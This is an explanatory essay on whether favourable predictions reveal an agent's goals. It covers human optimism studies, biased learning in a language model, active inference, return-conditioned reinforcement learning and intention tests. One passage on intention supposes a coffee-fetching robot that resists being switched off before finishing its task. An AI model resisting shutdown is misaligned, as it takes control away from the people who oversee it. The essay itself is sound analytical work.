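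They tested this on 102 students in Cardiff, using 40 events that included rarer good ones than Weinstein's. Wishful thinking should raise the ratings of rare good events, but on the statistical account those ratings should stay low, because most people will never experience such events. The students rated themselves as less likely than average to experience both the bad events (−0.32 on a scale from −5 to +5) and the good ones (−0.46). How common the students thought an event was explained 58.4% of the variation between events. Controllability added 6%, and its interaction with desirability another 4%, in the direction expected if people use control to get good things and avoid bad ones. Desirability on its own explained nothing. The result doesn't fully confirm the statistical account, because people would give similar answers if they thought about their own chances and forgot that the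 same applies to everyone else.

In a second experiment, the students were given the odds directly. Each saw a grid in which black squares stood for hospital beds contaminated with an often fatal virus, and estimated the chance that a patient would be put in one. The patient was "you" for half of the students and a student called Sarah for the other half. There was no sign of optimism at any of the three levels of risk, and the estimates for "you" were, if anything, slightly higher. Patients in this story can't choose their bed, so control can't affect anyone's chances. That makes the experiment a clean test for bias about uncontrollable events, but it is not much help in finding out whether a feeling of control adds its own bias.

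### What survives

Perceived control still correlates with favourable comparisons, but accurate people would show the same correlation. A favourable group average doesn't establish wishful thinking, at least with Weinstein's method. Better evidence of bias has to come from cases in which real control can't explain the result.

Dice are such a case. *What is unrealistic optimism?* (Jefferson, Bortolotti and Kuzmanovic, 2017) cites evidence that casino players think their chances are better, and bet more, when they throw the dice themselves. The control part is exactly zero with fair dice, so any extra confidence is bias.

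Another candidate is asymmetric belief updating, which means changing one's beliefs more after good news than after bad. In an experiment that Sharot, Korn and Dolan introduced in 2011, people estimate their risk of some misfortune, learn how common it is, and estimate their risk again. They tend to revise their estimates more when the news is good. Critics replied that the experimenters could mistake bad news for good. Jefferson and colleagues give the example of John, who believes that 25% of people have heart attacks and puts his own risk at 35% because of his family history. If he learns that the true rate is 30%, the experimenters could count this as good news because it is below 35%, but it is bad news because the rate is higher than he thought.

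Later experiments first asked people how common they thought the event was, and the asymmetry remained. Control doesn't easily explain it either. People who take precautions have a reason to give less weight to population figures, but that reason applies to good and bad figures alike. The asymmetry seems to be the strongest of the human findings, although Kuzmanovic, who co-wrote the review, also ran some of the experiments it relies on.

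A biased forecast occasionally produces some control. In another example from Jefferson and colleagues, a man's risk of a heart attack is 60%, he believes it is 30%, and his calm lowers it to 50%. Compared with the same man without the belief, the control part is −10 percentage points and the bias part is −20, so the belief helped him but was still too optimistic. How often this happens is an empirical question. *Optimism, Agency, and Success* (Bortolotti, 2018) argues that optimistic beliefs help when they keep people motivated through setbacks, but also reports that students with inflated views of their academic ability got no better grades than more realistic students and became less engaged over time.

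### Learning more from good news when the choice is one's own

A language model has shown a similar asymmetry. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude v1.3 choose repeatedly between two slot machines, with the results of earlier plays listed in the prompt. They then fitted a simple learning rule to its choices. The rule keeps a value V for each machine and, after a payment r, updates it with one of two learning rates:

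V ← V + α⁺(r − V) if r is above V

V ← V + α⁻(r − V) if r is below V

When the rates are equal, good and bad surprises count the same. The fitted rates were 0.87 for good surprises and 0.10 for bad ones, a larger gap than in people who did the same task.

Taken literally, such a rule makes forecasts too high. For a machine that pays 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, the average value settles at:

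V = pα⁺ / (pα⁺ + (1 − p)α⁻)

With the fitted rates, the agent ends up valuing a machine that pays out a quarter of the time at 0.74. None of that overestimate counts toward the control part, because it is an error about the machine the agent is actually playing.

The asymmetry depended on whose choice it was. In one version, the prompt attributed some of the listed plays to "someone else". On its own choices, the model's learning rates were 0.35 for good surprises and 0.08 for bad ones, but a single rate for both best described its learning from the other player's results. The machines' payout probabilities were the same whoever played, so the difference can't reflect real control over the odds. When the prompt also included what the unchosen machine would have paid, the model learned more from bad surprises about that machine than from good ones. Overall, the model learned most from results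 that confirmed its choice. Earlier experiments had found the same patterns in people.

To find out whether this was a defect, Schubert and colleagues trained small networks from scratch to earn as much as possible across many such tasks. The networks earned more than both the language model and the human players. Fitting the same rule to the networks' choices again showed an asymmetry for chosen machines, the reverse asymmetry for unchosen ones and no asymmetry for another player's results.

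Lopsided learning can help partly because good choices depend only on how the values rank, as with DQN in Pong. With the rates of 0.87 and 0.10, machines that pay 10% and 20% of the time settle at values of about 0.49 and 0.69. This gap is about twice the true one, so random fluctuations are less likely to hide it. The advantage disappears when payments are common, since machines that pay 80% and 90% of the time settle at 0.97 and 0.99.

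The networks also give a reason to be careful about calling the pattern optimism. Researchers estimate the learning rates by fitting a simple rule to an agent's choices, and an agent with accurate estimates could produce the same rates if it sensibly stuck with a good machine after a few losses. A habit of repeating the last choice might look similar. Schubert and colleagues accept that some other process could explain the fitted rates. They also leave open whether language models learn this way in tasks where it reduces their reward, as people sometimes do. Their language-model results come from a single model from 2023, so they are a weak guide to current models.

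## Can a prediction itself be a goal?

In active inference, a theory of brains and behaviour associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, the goals that an agent acts to make true are called preference priors. Researchers often describe these preferences as "prior beliefs", which makes them sound like forecasts. Whether the agent's forecasts have to be wrong depends on whether the preference is part of its predictive model or separate from it.

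### Active inference step by step

The agent starts with a generative model, which gives a joint probability to hidden states s, observations o and plans k. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, write it essentially as:

P(o, s, k) = P(k) P(s₁) ∏ P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, k) ∏ P(oₜ | sₜ)

A plan is a fixed sequence of actions. Papers on active inference call it a "policy", which means something else in reinforcement learning. The factor P(oₜ | sₜ) predicts what the agent will observe in each state. The factor P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, k) predicts where the plan's next action leads, so it is an ordinary action-conditioned world model. The agent can learn both from experience.

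After each observation, the agent updates Q, its estimate of which states it has been in and which states each plan would lead to. It does this by lowering a quantity called variational free energy, which Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, write as:

F = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s|o)] − ln P(o)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, D[Q ‖ P] = Σ Q ln(Q/P), measures how far the distribution Q is from P and is zero if they are equal. The first term therefore shrinks as the agent's estimate approaches the correct inference. The second term is the "surprise" of the observation, which is large if the observation had a low probability under the model.

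The preference prior, P*(s), is another distribution that gives high probability to the states the agent should reach, whatever plan it follows. In Torresan and colleagues' agents, the designer sets it in advance.

To compare plans, the agent calculates an expected free energy for each future step:

Gₜ(k) = D[Q(sₜ|k) ‖ P*(sₜ)] + E[H(P(oₜ|sₜ))] − Nₜ(k)

The first term, risk, is the distance between where the plan would lead and what the agent prefers. The second, ambiguity, is high if the plan leads to states in which observations are hard to predict (H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty). The last, novelty, is how much the agent expects to learn about its own model, and it makes the agent curious. Adding up the steps gives G(k), and the probability of each plan is then:

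Q(k) ∝ exp(−G(k) − F(k))

F(k) measures how poorly a plan fits the observations so far. For each possible next action, the agent adds up the probabilities of the plans that call for it, then takes the action with the highest total.

For the lamp robot, let P*(lit) be 0.99. The robot can see the lamp and knows how the switch works, so ambiguity and novelty are zero. Nothing has happened yet, so F is the same for every plan. Counting only the end of the episode, and assuming that a second press leaves a lit lamp lit, the numbers are:

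| Plan | Forecast for a lit lamp | Risk | Probability of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press, press | 0.99 | 0 | 0.365 |
| Press, wait | 0.9 | 0.144 | 0.316 |
| Wait, press | 0.9 | 0.144 | 0.316 |
| Wait, wait | 0 | 4.605 | 0.004 |

Plans that begin with a press have a total probability of 0.68, so the robot presses. All four forecasts are accurate, including the forecast of 0 for a plan the robot would hardly ever follow. If a cord replaces the dead switch, the robot will learn that pressing now leads to darkness, and the risk of every pressing plan will rise to 4.605. The robot will then pull the cord, so by that test a lit lamp is its goal.

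Sajid and colleagues point out that one can read a reward function as the logarithm of a preference prior, or the other way round. The robot's preference for light then corresponds to an extra reward of ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6. But matching a distribution differs slightly from maximising reward. With a perfect switch, the forecast probability of light after pressing would be 1 instead of 0.99, and the risk would rise from 0 to ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01, so a robot that minimises risk would slightly prefer the switch that sometimes fails.

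Uncertainty can also make a bad plan score well. Torresan and colleagues tested agents that had to cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite one in four moves. Only 6 of the 256 possible plans succeed. Agents whose preference prior specified only the final square sometimes assigned a higher probability to failing plans they had rarely tried than to plans that work.

As a simplified example, suppose P* gives 0.99 to the goal square at every step and divides the remaining 0.01 among the other eight. A confident forecast of being on a wrong square has a risk of ln(1/0.00125) ≈ 6.7, while a forecast that gives all nine squares the same probability has a risk of only 3.7. A working plan that spends three steps on other squares before it arrives has a total risk of about 20.1. A plan whose results are completely unknown scores better, with a total of about 15.0. A plan can therefore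 score well even when the agent doesn't predict success. The F term counts against plans with unknown results, but not always by enough to outweigh their lower risk.

When the designers instead gave the agents a separate preferred square for each step, with nearly all the probability on that square, all ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards.

### One biased model, or two separate parts

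Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum argue in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* that two different designs have been given the same name. Both belong to predictive processing, the theory that brains constantly predict their sensory input and work to reduce the errors in those predictions.

In the older design, a single model both predicts and motivates. If the model gives a lit lamp a probability of 0.99, the surprise term, −ln P(o), is 4.6 when the agent sees a dark lamp and 0.01 when it sees a lit one. The agent can reduce surprise by revising the model or by lighting the lamp. If it only revised the model, it would never act, so the prediction has to persist despite contrary evidence. On this account, people raise an arm by predicting the sensations of an arm that is already up. The prediction is wrong at first, and reflexes then move the arm until it is right.

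This design can make the forecast itself wrong. While the switch works, the robot can make its prediction come true. If someone cuts the wire, the robot has to keep predicting a lit lamp with probability 0.99 to stay motivated, even though the true probability is 0, so the whole 0.99 is bias. Junker and colleagues quote the philosopher Wanja Wiese, who wrote that such agents need "systematic misrepresentations of the environment".

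A 2009 simulation by Friston and others shows how a forecast can become a goal in this design. The experimenters first showed the agent the correct sequence of events without letting it intervene, so it learned the sequence as a spectator model would. When they then let it act, it acted to make its observations match what it had learned. The distribution that had accurately forecast someone else's success was now the agent's goal.

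The newer design, which Junker and colleagues trace to a 2015 paper by Friston and others, is the one set out above. It keeps predictions about the environment separate from the preference prior. Their example is an agent that prefers to see red but lives where everything is blue. As it explores, it learns to expect blue everywhere, but it still prefers red. Its forecasts can be entirely accurate without showing what it prefers.

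The two designs also differ in how easily an agent can change its mind about what is good. Junker and colleagues use the philosopher Colin Klein's example of someone who learns that the water is contaminated. In the single-model design, the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" has to persist through long periods of thirst without water, or it would stop driving the person to drink. But it also has to stop applying as soon as the person learns the water is unsafe, and the model would need a huge number of such exceptions. In the design with separate parts, only the person's preferences change.

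Defenders of the simpler picture can object that the preference prior is still a belief. A 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston describes it as a belief that the agent "will realize its preferences". Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" in this literature means any probability distribution. They think the distribution's role matters more, and this one is the standard for choosing plans and doesn't change as the agent learns about its environment.

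This reply works well when the designer fixes the preference prior, but less well when the agent learns it. In a 2021 model by Sajid and others, the agent comes to prefer whatever outcomes it observes most often. Junker and colleagues compare this agent to a visitor in a village with one restaurant who orders at random, notices that spaghetti has come up slightly more often, orders more of it, and concludes that it must be the favourite. In simulations where agents met obstacles more often than the goal, they learned to seek out obstacles. In an agent like this, the preference prior and the on-policy forecast converge on nearly the same numbers, so we can't tell which one is the goal by comparing them.

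### The dark room exchange

If an agent only tries to avoid prediction errors, it should find a dark, empty room and stay there, since nothing in the room will surprise it. People don't do this, and predictive processing has to explain why. Optimistic predictions are one answer to this "dark room problem". If an agent keeps predicting a full stomach as it gets hungry, its prediction errors will grow until it has to leave the room and eat.

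The psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone raised the problem in 2020. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark replied in *Controlled Optimism* that an agent's predictions must be optimistically biased to drive action. The best argument for this view is that some beliefs come true only if somebody holds them first. Placebos, for example, relieve pain because patients confidently expect relief. The effect varies with the patients' confidence and is measurable even in the spinal cord. Patients who expect too much are soon disappointed and become less confident, and this disappointment limits the bias.

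Van de Cruys and colleagues also claim to explain where goals come from. Each prediction has a "precision", roughly the confidence behind it, and a prediction with high precision leads to action instead of being revised to fit the evidence. A hunger striker's social expectations temporarily have more precision than the expectation of food. A girl who sees herself as brilliant at maths may study to make this true, but if she finds that she isn't good at it, she lowers the expectation, and the goal becomes an ordinary belief. A theory that starts from desires explains less about where goals come from, since it says very little to claim that people give to charity because they want to be charitable.

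Some of their evidence for bias is weaker. They cite the finding that most people think they are better than average at complex tasks, but most people can be better than average, just as most people can have a lower than average risk of lung cancer.

Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, answered that the word "optimistic" already presupposes desires. Predicting a feast with friends is optimistic for somebody who wants a feast, but an optimistic ascetic would predict a day of solitary meditation. A theory meant to replace desires with predictions therefore needs desires to determine which predictions to bias. Bodily needs can't determine this. Sun and Firestone imagine adding a drip and a thermostat to the dark room, so that every prediction about the body comes true, and doubt that anyone would stay.

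Their other argument is about pessimistic predictions. Someone predicts that they will drink too much on a night out, so they bring less cash and ask friends to keep watch. If predictions drove people to fulfil them, this one would make the person drink more, and the friends who heard it would help it come true. Likewise, people who expect a stock market crash don't set out to cause one, and people who expect their candidate to lose don't campaign for the opponent.

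A defender could reply that people don't know their real predictions, or that the real prediction is "I will drink too much or I will prevent it". Sun and Firestone object that the first reply makes people implausibly ignorant of their own minds, and that the second gives no way to determine which half of the prediction will come true.

A better reply appeals to precision. Van de Cruys and colleagues hold that action comes from precise predictions about one's own bodily movements, so an expected market crash need not trigger anything. This doesn't help with the night out, where the person is predicting their own drinking and may be very confident about it. One could say that the person withholds precision from predictions of unwanted behaviour, but Junker and colleagues point out that this kind of explanation tacitly relies on desires.

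With the preference prior kept separate, the night out is no longer a puzzle. Suppose the person predicts drinking too much with probability 0.8 on an ordinary evening and 0.2 if friends keep watch, and the preference prior gives drinking too much a probability of 0.05. The risk of each plan is:

Ordinary evening: 0.8 ln(0.8/0.05) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.95) ≈ 1.91

With friends watching: 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.95) ≈ 0.14

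The pessimistic prediction is an on-policy forecast and a good reason to do something else. A market crash that the person can't affect adds the same risk to every plan, so it makes no difference to the choice.

Sun and Firestone's pessimistic cases therefore count heavily against the single-model design but hardly at all against the other. Friston helped develop both designs, and a defender can switch to the second, but only by giving up the claim that prediction is the mind's only ingredient. Predictions can guide action without being biased. Controllability tests are based on the claim that they can't, and infer a goal from favourable predictions that appear only where the agent has control.

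### Planning by assuming success

Van de Cruys and colleagues say that planning "firmly assumes" the desired outcome and then infers which behaviour would bring it about. Planners in machine learning can work the same way, and a small example shows what can go wrong.

An agent can choose a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, or it can take a sure 5. The gamble is worth 1 on average. In 1,000 past episodes, the agent chose each option half the time, and about 50 of the gambles paid 10. A model that conditions on receiving 10 uses only those 50 episodes, and all of them are gambles:

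P(gamble | 10) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

An agent that follows this model always gambles. Its average payment falls from 3 to 1.

The calculation correctly answers a question about the past, since every episode that yielded 10 was a gamble. It fails as a plan because conditioning on the 10 raises the probability of gambling from 0.5 to 1, which the agent can bring about, but also raises the probability that a gamble yields 10 from 0.1 to 1, which it can't. If the agent's past behaviour is the reference policy, the forecast probability of receiving 10 rises by 0.95, from 0.05 to 1. Of this rise, 0.05 is control and 0.9 is bias.

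Control as inference is a more general version of the same idea. As Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, explains, drawing on a 2018 tutorial by Sergey Levine, it adds an artificial "optimality" variable to the model and conditions on it. A whole episode τ with total reward R(τ) then has the probability:

P(τ | optimal) ∝ P(τ) exp(R(τ))

This gives high payments a lot of extra weight, though it doesn't require the highest payment. The gamble's weight is 0.1e¹⁰ + 0.9e⁰ ≈ 2,204, against e⁵ ≈ 148 for the sure payment, so the agent gambles with probability 0.94. The result also depends on the units. If every payment is divided by ten, the probability of gambling drops to 0.42.

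Practical algorithms avoid most of the problem by keeping the environment's probabilities fixed and adjusting only the policy. If the actions start with equal probabilities, each then has a weight of exp(expected reward), which is e¹ for the gamble and e⁵ for the sure payment. The agent therefore gambles with a probability of only about 0.02.

Active inference needs a similar correction, even when the preference prior is separate from the predictive model. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) starts from a planner that multiplies its predictive model by the preference prior and applies ordinary inference to the product. Such a planner can settle on favourable events that no policy could bring about. The multiplication in effect merges the model and the prior back into one biased model.

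Their solution adds two kinds of correction. The first, which they take from work by Lázaro-Gredilla and others in 2024, is the entropy of the policy, where u is the action and x the state:

Σₜ H[q(uₜ | xₜ₋₁)]

Adding this to the quantity the planner minimises penalises random choice. If the preference prior is proportional to exp(reward), the planner then maximises expected reward. In the gamble, with the environment's probabilities held fixed, this removes the remaining 2%, so the agent always takes the sure 5.

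The second kind of correction adds the terms that turn this into expected free energy, including the reward for learning about the model. In three grid worlds, planners with both corrections did better than planners that lacked either.

### Asking a policy for a high return

Some policies learn directly from records of past returns. The best-known is the Decision Transformer from 2021, a network that learns from recorded episodes to predict the next action from the events so far and the return the episode went on to achieve. An engineer enters a high return, and the network outputs the actions that would typically come before it. This can work well in a deterministic environment, because repeating the actions repeats the result.

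Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed how imitating episodes that reached a target return fails when chance is involved. Their simplest test has three actions. One always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose on average, and one of them loses 2.5 on average but sometimes pays 1. In data from a random policy, a third of the episodes that paid 1 came from that gamble and two thirds from the safe action. A perfect imitator of those episodes would therefore average (1/3) × (−2.5) + (2/3) × 1 ≈ −0.17. A trained Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 at best, while the safe action always earns 1.

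More data doesn't help, because the proportion of lucky gambles stays the same. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the return-conditioned agent did no better with the full 5 million frames of data than with 5% of them.

Paster and colleagues also proved when a request will work. Let z be what the user asks for, such as a return of 10. An agent that has learned perfectly from unlimited data can reliably achieve z only if:

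P(next state | history, action) = P(next state | history, action, z achieved)

Once the action is known, learning that the episode achieved z must give no further information about how the environment responded. A payment of 10 fails this test because it reveals that the gamble succeeded.

Their remedy, ESPER, sorts recorded episodes into groups. A second network predicts each next state with the help of the group label, and training changes the labels until they no longer improve its predictions. ESPER then replaces each episode's return with the average for its group. In the example of the 10 and the sure 5, the groups would be the gambles and the sure payments, with averages of 1 and 5. The highest return anyone can request is 5, and requesting it produces the right choice. ESPER earned the full return of 1 in the three-action test. In the game 2048, it earned 0.81, against 0.57 for the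 Decision Transformer.

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, proposed a similar remedy, whose name comes from the Stoic advice to separate what one can control from what one can't. The policy conditions on a learned summary z of the future, and training requires z to carry no information about chance events. If I(X; Y | W) stands for how much X reveals about Y once W is known, the two conditions are:

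I(rₜ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0

I(sₜ₊₁; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0

The summary may therefore reveal what the agent will do but not whether it will be lucky. To act, the system samples many possible summaries, estimates the average return for each, and follows the best. Yang and colleagues proved that this estimate equals the return the policy will get if the data reflect the real environment and training leaves no errors. Under those conditions, the system forecasts a high return only if the corresponding behaviour earns one.

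One test of Dichotomy of Control uses two slot machines. The better machine pays 90% of the time, but the recorded player used it for only 10% of plays. The worse one pays 10% of the time and got the other 90% of plays. Both machines therefore produced the same number of wins (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1), so a policy that conditions on winning picks each half the time and wins 50% of its plays. Dichotomy of Control comes close to the best possible 90%.

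Dichotomy of Control's advantage depended on how often the recorded player acted at random. In a slippery version of FrozenLake, the ice-crossing game, it did about as well as the Decision Transformer when the player acted at random 30% of the time. At 70%, the Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain imitation, while Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably well.

### When imitating success is safe

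The slot machine result looks less bad in comparison with the recorded player, who won only 18% of the time. Conditioning on winning raised this to 50%. Russo proves that this is no accident. If "success" is exactly what one cares about, imitating the actions from successful episodes never lowers the success rate. By Bayes' rule, the new policy is:

π₊(a|s) = π(a|s) Q^π(s, a) / V^π(s)

Here the only reward is 1 for success, so Q^π and V^π are probabilities of success. The new policy takes actions more often if they succeeded more often than average. For a single decision, the relative improvement is:

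(V^π₊ − V^π) / V^π = Var[Q^π] / (V^π)²

The variance is over the actions the old policy would take. For the slot machines, it is 0.0576. Dividing this by 0.18² gives 1.78, which equals the relative rise from 0.18 to 0.5.

The method can still give disappointing results, but when it does, it has barely changed the policy. Suppose two machines pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and the old policy uses them equally. Conditioning on success raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the possible gain.

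This doesn't contradict the failures from 2022, because a return above some threshold isn't the same thing as a good average return. Russo describes a way to define success that respects the average. Scale all returns to lie between 0 and 1, then label each episode a success with a probability equal to its return. In the example of the 10 and the sure 5, a sure payment counts as a success half the time and a gamble 0.1 × 1 = 10% of the time. Starting from equal use of both:

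P(gamble | success) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17

The average payment rises from 3 to 4.33, whereas conditioning on a payment of 10 lowered it to 1. A second round reduces the probability of gambling to 0.04.

Thresholds can sometimes help. In Russo's simulation with 100 options, 99 give rewards that average 0.5 but are usually close to 0 or 1, and one reliably gives about 0.9. A moderately high threshold picks out the reliable option and improves the policy faster than the random labels do. If the threshold is too high, it favours the erratic options, whose rewards occasionally exceed 0.9, and the average reward falls.

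Even with the right definition of success, the successful episodes are not a forecast of how well the new policy will do, because they contain both good actions and good luck, and the policy can copy only the actions. The text a language model writes is an exception. Developers often train a model on its own correct answers, and each token the model chooses is added directly to the text so far, so an answer contains no lucky events between one token and the next.

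## Why can a controllability test mistake a forecast for a goal?

In a controllability test, a tester infers a goal when a system's predictions are favourable for outcomes it can control but not for outcomes it can't. To test whether the lamp robot has the goal of a lit lamp, the tester would compare its predictions about the lamp and the weather. A biased believer, which tends to predict good outcomes, should make overly favourable predictions about both. A system that acts to make its predictions come true can't do so for the weather, so its predictions should be favourable only for the lamp.

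The idea fits the theory that predictions drive action. Van de Cruys and colleagues hold that a prediction can work more like a goal or more like a belief, depending on how confident the agent is that its actions can bring about the predicted state. If they are right, it makes sense to look for goals in favourable predictions about controllable outcomes. But an accurate forecast also looks most favourable when the agent can control the outcome.

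### What four systems predict

In the table below, the numbers for the accurate agent and the spectator model follow from the lamp example, and the other two rows are stipulated. The system with a preference prior gives the lit lamp a probability of 0.99 because a designer chose that number, and it forecasts the weather accurately.

For the biased believer, the table borrows a rule from a simulation of gambling and risk-taking, *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error Explains the Relation between Risk-taking, Gambling, Sensation-seeking and Low Fear* (2014). The rule weights the probability of each outcome by e^v, where v is the outcome's value. If the good outcome is worth 1 and the bad one 0, a true probability p becomes:

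f = pe / (pe + 1 − p)

| System | Lamp lit | Dry tomorrow | Result of the test | Is a lit lamp its goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate agent | 0.99 | 0.3 | goal | unknown |
| Spectator model | 0.99 | 0.3 | goal | no |
| Biased believer (stipulated) | 0.996 | 0.54 | bias | unknown |
| Preference prior on the lamp (stipulated) | 0.99 | 0.3 | goal | yes |

The test does identify the biased believer, almost entirely from its weather forecasts. About 15 days of weather are enough to show that 0.54 is too high by two standard errors. Showing the same for 0.996 would take about 1,000 runs, because a skilled robot succeeds so often that a forecast can't be much too high. The result doesn't show what the biased believer's goals are, since an agent can be too hopeful and still want the lamp lit.

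The other three systems give identical predictions. If all four were equally likely beforehand, ruling out the biased believer raises the probability of a preference prior and that of a spectator model from 1/4 to 1/3 each.

### The spectator argument

More accurate forecasts would not fix this. If we train a predictor on long enough recordings of any accurate agent that passes the test, the predictor will learn to make the same on-policy forecasts as the agent for every outcome, controllable or not. A test that uses only those forecasts must therefore give both systems the same result. But the predictor has no goal for the lamp, because it has no actions it could change if the lamp stopped lighting.

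One could fairly read the test as applying only to agents that can control the lamp, which excludes the spectator. But then only the robot's ability to press a switch separates it from the spectator, and we knew about that ability before looking at any forecast. Among robots that do press the switch, the forecasts are still the same whether the robot wants the light, wants the click or presses only out of habit.

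In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) use the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's account of intention. On this account, someone acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if they want it, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A high forecast is at most evidence of the belief. People can also have the belief alone, like Sun and Firestone's investor who expects a market crash and does nothing to cause one. Ashton and Franklin argue that agents trained by trial and error can have intentions without planning, since Duff's account doesn't mention plans. They may be right, but one would still have to show that the agent acts because of what it predicts.

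### Looking for errors instead of high numbers

A defender could tighten the test by requiring predictions to be too high, so that it counts only the bias part of a forecast and not the control part. The accurate agent and the spectator then no longer pass. Suppose the designer sets the preference prior at 0.999, which the robot can't reach. Its prediction for the lamp is 0.009 too high and its prediction for the weather is correct, so the tightened test correctly identifies the goal.

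With the prior at 0.99, the tightened test detects no goal, because the robot lights the lamp at exactly the rate the prior specifies. The test detects a goal only when the agent falls short of it, so it will miss the goals of the most competent agents.

The tightened test still assumes that a biased believer is hopeful about everything, which is doubtful. *Optimistic Risk Perception* distinguishes a general tendency to assume that one's actions will succeed from a tendency to expect particular outcomes. Suppose a robot has only the general tendency and believes that each press works 97% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. It predicts a lit lamp with probability 1 − 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.9991 and a dry day with probability 0.3. It passes the tightened test because it overestimates how reliable its own presses are.

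Trained networks come close to this pattern. Schubert and colleagues tested a language model and small networks, which learned more from good surprises than from bad ones only after their own choices. For a slot machine that pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, the fitted learning rates imply that the language model's estimate settles around 0.35/(0.35 + 0.08) = 0.81 if it plays the machine itself and 0.5 if it watches. These results are inferred from choices, because nobody asked the model or the networks for a forecast, but they suggest that a learned bias can be confined to the agent's own actions.

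Human optimism also varies from event to event. *Warmth and competence predict overoptimistic beliefs for out-group but not in-group members* cites studies in which people are optimistic about events they can control, but judge their own chances to be the same as other people's for events they can't. As Harris and colleagues argued, people with accurate expectations would give the same pattern of answers.

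### Forecasts that outlive the switch

Suppose someone disconnects the switch overnight without telling anyone. The true probability of a lit lamp is now 0, but the robot's critic learned its estimate when the switch worked. If the critic moves a fraction α of the way towards each new result, its estimate after n dark evenings is:

vₙ = 0.99(1 − α)ⁿ

With α = 0.1, the estimate is still 0.35 after ten evenings, and it takes 44 to fall below 0.01. If training has ended, α is 0 and the estimate never falls, so the robot keeps predicting light and pressing the dead switch every evening. Ashton and Franklin describe an agent whose training has ended as looking up its actions in a static policy, and a stored value estimate is static in the same way.

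This looks a lot like devotion to a goal to someone who doesn't know about the switch. The prediction is too high for the lamp and right for the weather, and it persists despite the evidence, as a motivating prediction must in the single-model design of predictive processing. A worn switch produces the same pattern even for an observer who knows about the wear, because the lamp is still controllable and the old forecast of 0.99 is now 0.15 too high.

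One way to check is to let the critic resume learning. A stale forecast will then decay, whereas a preference prior that the designer fixed will stay where it is. (A preference prior that the agent learns from experience could decay as well.)

A network can still update its forecasts after its weights are frozen. Schubert and colleagues froze their networks' weights before testing them, and the networks still learned which slot machines paid well because their input included earlier results. A lamp robot with a memory of recent evenings could lower its forecast in the same way.

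### Side effects pass and wishes fail

The lamp robot can control the switch's click as well as it can control the light, and it predicts the click even more confidently. The test would therefore count clicking among the robot's goals, along with using electricity and wearing out the switch. A stricter test that also required forecast errors would exclude the click, but it would exclude the light for the same reason.

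*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that separates intended outcomes from side effects. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that action just as good for the agent. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were certain to get the money anyway.

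For a robot that values only a lit lamp, pressing the button is worth 0.99. If the lamp were guaranteed to light without a press, waiting would be worth 1, so the robot intends the light. If instead a loudspeaker were guaranteed to click without a press, waiting would still be worth 0, so the robot doesn't intend the click.

This definition counts steps towards a goal as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, run the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished, because it could skip any of these steps if that step were guaranteed to happen anyway. For the lamp robot, the current in the wire is a step towards its goal, but the click is not.

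A test that guarantees one outcome at a time can miss an intention. Ward and colleagues imagine that Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to reduce her taxes. No single benefit would be enough to make her give. If she were guaranteed only the tax reduction, she might still give for the other two reasons. Their full definition therefore uses a smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make not giving just as good.

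*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses the idea to build behavioural tests for language models. In its example, a user reports a heart attack and GPT-4 tells them to call an ambulance. If GPT-4 changes its advice when the user says an ambulance is already on its way, that is evidence that it intended the call.

The controllability test can also make the opposite error and miss a goal because the agent can't affect the outcome. Training rewarded the robot for dry weather, and perhaps it would pull a lever that cleared the clouds if there were one. There is no such lever, so its accurate forecast stays at 0.3 and the test finds no goal. The test also misses goals that the agent is bad at reaching. A robot whose presses rarely worked would give a lit lamp a low probability, however much it wanted the lamp on.

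### Disturbing the outcome

An older method ignores forecasts and interferes with the outcome itself. The psychologist William Powers thought of behaviour as a way of keeping certain perceptions steady while the world disturbs them. In the experiments of Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, a volunteer moved a handle and watched a cursor on a screen. The cursor's position c was the sum of the handle's position h and a slowly changing disturbance d, which a computer generated and the volunteer couldn't see:

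c = h + d

When practised volunteers tried to hold the cursor still, they kept its typical deviation to about 2% of the full scale. To do so, they had to move the handle in a near mirror image of the disturbance.

Another experiment used four cursors, each with its own disturbance. The handle moved all four by equal amounts, two in one direction and two in the other. The volunteer picked one cursor and held it still while the others wandered. The volunteer could have controlled any of the four positions, but only one was the volunteer's goal.

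Powers identified it by comparing how much each cursor moved with how much it should have moved if the handle and the disturbance were unrelated. The variances of unrelated quantities add up, which gives a stability factor S:

V_expected = V_h + V_d

S = 1 − √(V_expected / V_observed)

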